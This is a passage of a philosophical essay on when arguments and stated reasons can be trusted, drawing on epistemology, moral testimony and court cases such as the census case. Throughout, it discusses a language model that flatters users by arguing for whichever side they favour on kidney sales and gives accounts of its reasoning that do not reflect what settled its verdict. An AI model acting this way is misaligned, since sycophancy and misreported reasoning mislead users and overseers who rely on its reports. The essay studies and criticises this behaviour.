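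The best-known example of rejecting an argument because its conclusion is implausible is G. E. Moore's reply to scepticism, which Kelly (2008) develops in *Common Sense as Evidence*. A sceptic argues, from premises that each seem plausible, that we know nothing about the external world, which would mean that nobody knows whether it has ever rained in New Jersey. A follower of Moore replies that people do know this, so the sceptic's argument must be unsound, even if nobody can say where it goes wrong. Kelly's general principle is that the more credible a belief is, the less credible it is that an argument against it is sound. Someone who finds each premise plausible can therefore rationally stop believing that all of them are true after seeing what they imply.

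Common sense has often been wrong. Physics has overturned some very basic beliefs about space and time, and one could object that philosophy might do the same. Kelly replies that even people who think a scientific theory is absurd can check whether its surprising predictions come true, whereas philosophical theories rarely offer this kind of test. Some philosophers hold that there are no chairs, for example, but Kelly points out that nobody expects to confirm this by observation. Moral arguments have the same limitation. No experiment could show that selling a kidney is permissible, although a surgeon could discover that the operation is safer than people thought.

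Kelly also admits that people who start with badly mistaken beliefs may never reason their way out of them. He thinks any plausible method can fail in this way, including scientific methods when the evidence is misleading.

The Moorean reply is only as strong as the belief it defends. Kelly distinguishes a hard core of common sense, such as the belief that many people have lived on the earth, from local opinions that later generations reject, such as old beliefs about the intelligence of different races. The belief that torturing people for fun is wrong might be a moral counterpart to the hard core, but the belief that selling kidneys is wrong is not, since thoughtful people have disputed it for decades. Someone who believes that selling kidneys is wrong can count that belief as evidence against the argument, but not as a refutation.

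### Rejecting an argument without refuting it

Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, goes further than Kelly. He argues that people can sometimes know that an argument is misleading even after they have studied it for a long time, found every step compelling and failed to find a flaw. Everyone accepts this in easy cases. A person who can't find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 equals 0 still knows that it contains one. Fantl thinks the same can be true of arguments about controversial questions in ethics, politics and religion.

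Fantl argues that failing to find a flaw in an argument is often weak evidence that there isn't one, especially when the argument uses methods that the reader can't reliably assess. Someone who has never studied probability theory should expect to find a misleading statistical argument convincing, so their being convinced is weak evidence that the argument is sound. They can keep their original belief if they know it to be true on grounds they do understand, though Fantl accepts that a seemingly flawless argument sometimes destroys a person's knowledge.

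Fantl also concludes that people shouldn't be open-minded toward an argument they know is misleading, because they would then be willing to lose confidence in something true. He contrasts this with an ideal he finds in a speech by Barack Obama, who told students to argue with speakers they disagree with. According to that ideal, a listener who can't find what is wrong with a claim should consider that it may be right.

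The difficulty with Fantl's position is that people who know something and people who are confidently mistaken can feel equally sure. A slaveholder who couldn't answer an abolitionist's argument might have told himself that it must contain a mistake. Fantl can correctly say that the slaveholder did not *know* that slavery was permissible, since it wasn't, but that would not have helped the slaveholder notice his error.

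Fantl's treatment also fits the kidney argument poorly. The argument is short and uses ordinary words, so a reader can't easily plead a lack of technical training, except perhaps about the medical statistics. But even a professional philosopher who fails to think of another moral difference in ten minutes has only weak evidence for premise 3.

Fantl adds that authors who present the opposing case well teach readers how to evaluate the argument, which makes it harder for them to dismiss it. The model could have done this by explaining the objection about exploitation and then answering it. A reader who understood the objection and the answer and still found no flaw would have much better evidence for premise 3.

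### Repugnance as evidence

The bioethicist Leon Kass gives a different reason for trusting a conviction that one can't defend. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), an essay against human cloning, he argues that repugnance is in crucial cases "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples include incest between father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He doubts that anyone can fully explain the horror of these acts by argument, but he thinks we shouldn't trust the horror less because of that. On this view, the participants in the moral dumbfounding studies could have been right to condemn the siblings even after they ran out of arguments.

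Critics usually reply that repugnance has protected a great deal of prejudice. Many white Americans once felt revulsion at marriages between Black and white people, and would have said that their feelings expressed something deeper than argument. Martha Nussbaum's *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) describes how societies have used disgust to justify mistreating Jews, women, gay people and members of low castes. Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he gives no reliable way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice, and without one, the strength of the feeling can't establish which it is.

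A reader can still try to find out what the feeling is about. Suppose someone is repelled by kidney sales but admires people who donate a kidney to a stranger. The operation is the same, so their repugnance must be about something else, probably the payment. If they don't mind paying divers for dangerous work, they don't object to payment for risk in general. Their repugnance might be about buying a part of someone's body, or about the kind of person who would be desperate enough to sell. Either could be a moral difference that makes premise 3 false, and the reader can examine it like any other reason. If no such reason holds up, the reader has some reason to trust the feeling less.

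### What the flipped verdict adds

Suppose a reader thinks kidney sales are wrong, and a friend who approves of them sends the reader the model's argument. The reader checks the argument and finds no flaw, but still feels the conclusion is wrong. Later, the reader learns that the model argues for whichever side its user favours.

An example with invented numbers shows how this discovery should affect the reader. Imagine 1,000 disputed acts, each with an argument that it is permissible. The reader starts out 80 percent confident that each act is wrong. If that confidence is well placed, 200 of the acts are permissible. Suppose 100 of these have sound arguments and the other 100 have unsound arguments for a true conclusion. The arguments for the 800 wrong acts are all unsound, since their conclusions are false.

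The reader finds no flaw in 90 percent of the sound arguments. If the flaws in the author's unsound arguments are usually easy to spot, the reader might find no flaw in only 20 percent of those. The reader then passes 90 sound arguments, 20 unsound arguments for permissible acts and 160 arguments for wrong acts. The conclusion is true in 110 of these 270 arguments, or 41 percent. Finding no flaw in one of this author's arguments should therefore roughly double the reader's confidence that the act is permissible, from 20 to 41 percent.

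If the author can write a plausible case for almost anything, the reader might find no flaw in half of the unsound arguments. The conclusion is then true in 140 of the 540 arguments the reader finds no flaw in, or 26 percent, so an argument from this author should hardly change the reader's mind.

A reader who learns about the flip has reason to move from the first estimate toward the second, because the flip shows that the model can produce a presentable argument whichever side is right. Their confidence that kidney sales are permissible should then fall back toward the original 20 percent, but not below it.

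The discovery also affects whether a reader should accept the argument's conclusion or keep the conviction that kidney sales are wrong and reject premise 3. Premise 3 had been supported by the reader's own failure to think of another moral difference and by a well-informed model's apparent judgment that there was none. The flip removes only the model's support. A reader who had looked for a difference only briefly now has much less reason to accept premise 3, while one who had spent weeks on the literature about exploitation, consent and free donation has almost as much reason as before.

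But the flip doesn't make the reader's original conviction any more reliable. If the reader had asked the model directly, it would have generated an argument that buyers exploit the sellers' poverty, and the reader would probably have found no flaw in it either.

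## What a sound argument does not supply

A reader who has confirmed every premise of the kidney argument has what they need to decide about kidney sales. But a sound argument can still be no use for the other purposes people have in asking for reasons. They also ask in order to learn whether they can trust the speaker about things they can't check, and to predict what the speaker will say next time. When the speaker has power over them, they want reasons they can hold the speaker to.

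### Taking the speaker's word

Most readers of the kidney argument will take premise 3 partly on trust. Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe something on a speaker's word, and one case they debate is Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher. Stella, who teaches fourth grade, has read the textbooks and accepts that the evidence for evolution is overwhelming, but her faith keeps her from believing it. She keeps her religion out of the classroom, so she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Some philosophers hold that speakers can pass on only what they know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, their opponents argue that the pupils now know what Stella told them, although she doesn't know it herself.

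Lackey argues that what matters is whether the speaker's statements are reliable. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, accepts that people can learn from a reliable speaker who is not a reliable believer. One reply is that someone earlier in the chain of testimony must still have the knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of the biologists who wrote Stella's textbooks, though Lackey and others have offered counterexamples to this reply too. A language model that repeats a death rate from a medical journal is in much the same position as Stella, whether or not it believes anything.

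On this account, a false self-report does no harm in itself. If Stella falsely told her pupils that the fossils had convinced her, they could still learn from her about *Homo erectus*. The untruth would matter only if it showed that her other statements were unreliable, and reliability varies by topic. Your friends are probably very reliable about what music they like and less reliable about politics. A model might likewise be reliable about surgical deaths but not about its own reasoning. The flipped verdict does damage premise 3, because it shows that the model's statements about moral differences depend on who is asking, whereas Stella would tell any class the same thing.

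Zimmerman doubts that a speaker's beliefs matter as little as Lackey suggests. Suppose the pupils find out that Stella doesn't believe what she teaches. Some won't care, but others may wonder how she resists the evidence and why she thinks her life is better for it, and they may come to agree with her. If so, their trust rested partly on the assumption that she believed what she taught. Zimmerman adds that liars, flatterers and schemers "vastly outnumber" conscientious speakers like Stella, so listeners are usually right to reject statements that don't reflect the speaker's views.

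Philosophers also disagree about whether listeners need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing what the speaker says. *Reductionists* hold that they do, since otherwise listeners could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger. *Non-reductionists* think people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. For example, a traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

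A non-reductionist could therefore defend a user who simply believed premise 3. A reductionist would ask how often the model had been right about moral questions, and hardly anyone could answer that. Once the user learns about the flip, both sides agree that it is a reason for doubt.

### When the speaker vouches

Moran holds that telling people something means taking responsibility for its truth, and that reliability isn't all that matters. In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) argues that the souls in heaven imagined by the ancient philosopher Plotinus, which see one another's thoughts and have no need of speech, would be missing something. When someone has hurt you, you may want an apology even if their remorse is plain from their face, because by apologising they own up to the remorse and address it to you. Similarly, someone who tells you a fact accepts the burden of clarifying or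 justifying it if you ask.

Moran exempts proofs and debates, in which the reasons can be convincing whatever the speaker believes. In an exam, a student can outline a lecturer's account of the American Civil War without accepting it or deceiving anybody. So Moran can accept the merits view when a user asks a model for the best case for kidney sales. But a user who asks whether selling a kidney is permissible, and gets an answer with reasons, will think the model is telling them whether it is.

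The damage from a false self-report depends partly on whether the speaker knows it is false. A speaker who knowingly misreports their reasons offers an assurance in bad faith, and the listener has grounds to complain even if the argument is sound. An honest mistake is less serious. For Moran, sincere speakers say what they take themselves to believe, so they can be sincere and still be wrong about themselves. But he concedes that if people were typically wrong about their own beliefs, there would probably be no practice of testimony.

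The shoppers who misreported why they chose a pair of stockings could still be right about which pair they preferred. But the flattering model said yes to one user and no to another, so it is hard to say what belief it was expressing, let alone why it held it.

Lackey objects to views like Moran's. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Your friend assured only you, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, it is hard to see why her belief is less justified than yours.

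This objection is strong against Moran's view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that an assurance is a special reason to believe what you are told. It is weaker against the idea that an assurance gives you a claim on the speaker. If the shop turns out to be shut, you can complain to your friend, but Evelyn can't. Someone who finds the kidney argument in a screenshot is in Evelyn's position. They can ask whether the model is reliable, but they have received no assurance from it.

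A model may not be able to make commitments to anyone. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tests this using the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can hold you to. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban, partly because such companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that these companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claim and make a ban easier to defend, but it never withdrew the claim.

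This was one conversation, and the studies were imaginary, so a careful person might also have answered hypothetically. Muhammad concedes that people often gloss over their own reversals too. But his practical warning doesn't depend on the test. If institutions treat a model's explanation as though someone were answerable for it, they can shift responsibility away from the people who ought to bear it.

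### Taking a moral view on trust

Even a trustworthy speaker might be the wrong source for a moral belief. If a friend tells you that the taco truck is open, you can take their word for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is far less clear whether you can be justified in believing that eating carne asada is wrong solely because your friend said so.

Alison Hills discusses a similar case in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes this. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks *moral understanding*, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to apply those reasons to similar cases. Without it, she can't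 justify herself to other people or do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

Paulina Sliwa replies in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012) that people rely on moral advice all the time and there is nothing wrong with this. Someone who suspects that their own interests are distorting their judgment may ask a friend what to do. Deferring to a friend who sees the matter more clearly can then be the responsible choice.

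If Hills is right, the model's argument could be worth more than its verdict. A reader who follows the argument can come to understand why kidney sales are permissible, if they are. The user's opinion produced the argument, but that doesn't affect this understanding. Soundness alone, however, doesn't provide understanding. Suppose every statement in a sealed envelope is true, and one of them is that selling a kidney is permissible. It follows that selling a kidney is permissible. This argument is sound, but someone who accepted it could not explain the conclusion any better than Eleanor could.

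Sliwa's defence doesn't help the flattering model much. A man who hopes to sell his kidney has good reason to consult somebody who doesn't share his hopes, but if he mentions them to the model, its advice will reflect them.

### Predicting the next verdict

Suppose a doctor refuses to prescribe an antibiotic and explains that the patient has a virus. If that was her reason, she will probably prescribe one when he comes back with a bacterial infection. If she refused because he had been rude to her, she may refuse again. Her explanation is medically correct either way, but it helps him predict her behaviour only if it was why she refused.

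The kidney premises also predict the model's answers poorly, because those answers follow the user's opinion instead. Learning that the argument is sound wouldn't improve the prediction, because soundness concerns what is permissible rather than what the model will say about it.

Babic and colleagues agree that people want to know one another's motives to decide whom to trust, but they think it is a mistake to extend this habit to machines, which have no readily discernible motives and "are only useful or not useful". A hospital can judge a program by its track record, but that record is most informative about cases like those already in it. For a new kind of case, it helps to know what the program was responding to. For example, a program that had diagnosed thousands of patients correctly by recognising one hospital's scanner would have an excellent record there but would start making mistakes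 at other hospitals.

Stated reasons that did not motivate a decision can also help predict later ones if people are later held to them. A court's published reasoning can bind later judges whatever the author's motives were, so lawyers use it to forecast rulings. A politician who supports a policy to please a donor but defends it on principle may later find it embarrassing to abandon the principle. A chatbot is under no such pressure, because what it tells one user does not commit it to telling the next user the same thing.

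### Judges and their motives

Courts have long judged stated reasons whose real causes they can't see. Babic and colleagues use appeal courts as a model for how to treat machines' decisions. Suppose a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor tends to favour the police. An appeal judge may suspect that this tendency explains a ruling, but will still check the reasons in the written opinion for errors.

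In another of their examples, a judge must decide whether the phrase "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act includes wetlands. The judge might cite the links between wetlands and rivers, or evidence of what the drafters intended. Whether the judge personally wants to protect wetlands doesn't affect how persuasive the interpretation is. But Babic and colleagues allow exceptions in extreme cases, such as if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

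Legal scholars have long argued about how sincere a judge's opinion has to be. In 1929 the Texas judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted that he waited for a hunch to decide difficult cases and worked out the justification afterwards. David Shapiro's "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987) argues that statutes and precedents can't restrain judges who feel free to believe one thing about them and write another.

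Scott Altman's "Beyond Candor" (1990) agrees that judges shouldn't lie but questions whether they should examine their own motives closely. A judge who wrongly believes that the law settles nearly every case may follow it more carefully than one who has noticed how much it leaves open. Altman's judge gives an unfaithful justification in good faith, and the public may benefit. That benefit depends on the judge's mistake making the decision depend more on the law. The kidney model's false account doesn't make its verdicts depend more on the facts about kidneys.

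### The census question

Wilbur Ross, the U.S. Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in voting. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law allowed him to ask the question and that the evidence before him supported his choice, but it rejected his explanation, which appeared to be false.

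Ross began trying to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record suggested that he was thinking about voting rights at the time. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". He first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers expressed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself. Commerce staff contributed heavily to their request letter, and the Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

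The Court concluded that the voting-rights rationale, the only reason Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived". It sent the decision back to his department but did not rule that a citizenship question was unlawful. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the Justice Department announced five days later that the census form would not include the question.

The Court objected because the explanation didn't match what had happened, not because the reasoning was *post hoc*. It accepted that officials arrive with policies they already favour, ask lawyers to find a legal basis for them, and have political reasons they don't mention. But the law requires agencies to explain themselves so that courts and the public can scrutinise their reasons, and accepting contrived ones "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise".

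Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, dissented from this part of the ruling. He objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He also disputed the facts, arguing that the record showed at most that Ross had several reasons, and that Ross's changes to his original plan after hearing from the Census Bureau suggested a genuine process.

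Thomas warned that a suspicious judge could make almost any decision look like a conspiracy. His example was a set of internet regulations from 2015, which a dissenting commissioner had blamed entirely on pressure from President Obama. If critics could defeat sound policies by accusing officials of bad faith, courts would spend their time on motives instead of on the policies. This is a serious problem, which the majority tried to limit by requiring strong evidence of bad faith before a court looks into an official's thinking.

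### The Chenery rule

Both opinions cite *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), which established that a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The commission claimed that earlier court rulings required this. The Supreme Court disagreed and would not uphold the order on grounds the commission hadn't given. The commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and policy, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

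The commission could therefore lawfully reach that result, but only for a sound reason. Under the *Chenery* rule, a government lawyer can't save a badly reasoned order by offering a new, better argument in court. The rule doesn't usually require a court to ask whether the stated reason was the officials' real reason, but the majority in the census case went further and asked.

*Chenery* treats lower courts differently. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeal court can uphold the judgment for the right reason. This favours the merits view even more than Babic and colleagues' analogy does, because the appeal court can supply a sound argument that the trial judge never gave.

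### Why the courts treat these cases differently

An appeals court can decide for itself whether the Clean Water Act covers wetlands, so it can correct a trial judge's mistake about this whatever caused it. The census question was different because the law let the Secretary choose between more than one lawful option. The Court could only review how he had used that discretion, not substitute its own preference. If his stated reason played no part in the decision, the Court had no genuine explanation to review.

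Bribery shows that discretion isn't the only thing that matters. A judge who takes a bribe may still interpret a statute correctly. But each side has a right to a judge it might have persuaded, and the bribe is good evidence that the side that didn't pay would not have persuaded this judge. By contrast, a tendency to favour the police varies in strength, and a conscientious judge may overcome it.

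Motives are also hard to prove. Nobody can rerun a trial with a different defendant to see whether the judge's background decided it. The record of Ross's decision included more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, and Thomas was still unconvinced. These practical grounds for not examining motives apply less strongly to models, because researchers can rerun their decisions.

A reader who only wants to know whether kidney sales are permissible can, like the appeal court, judge the argument and replace a bad premise with a better one. People subject to a model's decisions are not in that position. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who is low in the queue for a transplant. The automated system's stated reason might be his poor chance of surviving long after the operation, when it actually ranked him low because of where he lives.

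Ranking patients by expected survival might be defensible, but so might ranking them by need or time spent waiting. A good argument for ranking by expected survival doesn't show that the system ranked a particular patient, or the patients above him, that way. He can reasonably ask for the real basis of his ranking, even if the argument would justify the place he got.

Babic and colleagues point out that even a false justification can act as a check on power, because it gives other people something to scrutinise. The census case supports this, since Ross's explanation gave his opponents a specific claim to compare with the documents. But the check worked because they exposed the explanation as false. If they had only refuted it on its merits, his staff could have looked for another. Babic and colleagues also accept that a misleading story is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads.

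### What developers promise

AI companies have made some public commitments about honest reasoning. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude not to pursue hidden agendas or lie about its reasoning. It also says that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer may be exploratory but should reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. In a 2025 version, OpenAI told models not to mislead users by making intentionally false statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

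A ban on lying doesn't cover every unfaithful justification. The kidney model could give a false account of its verdict without intending to deceive anyone, just as Moran's sincere speaker can be mistaken about themselves. Anthropic's request that written reasoning reflect the true reasoning is stricter, because an honest mistake would also fail to meet it. To meet it, the kidney model would have to identify and report that the user's approval had settled its verdict, or stop basing its verdict on that approval.
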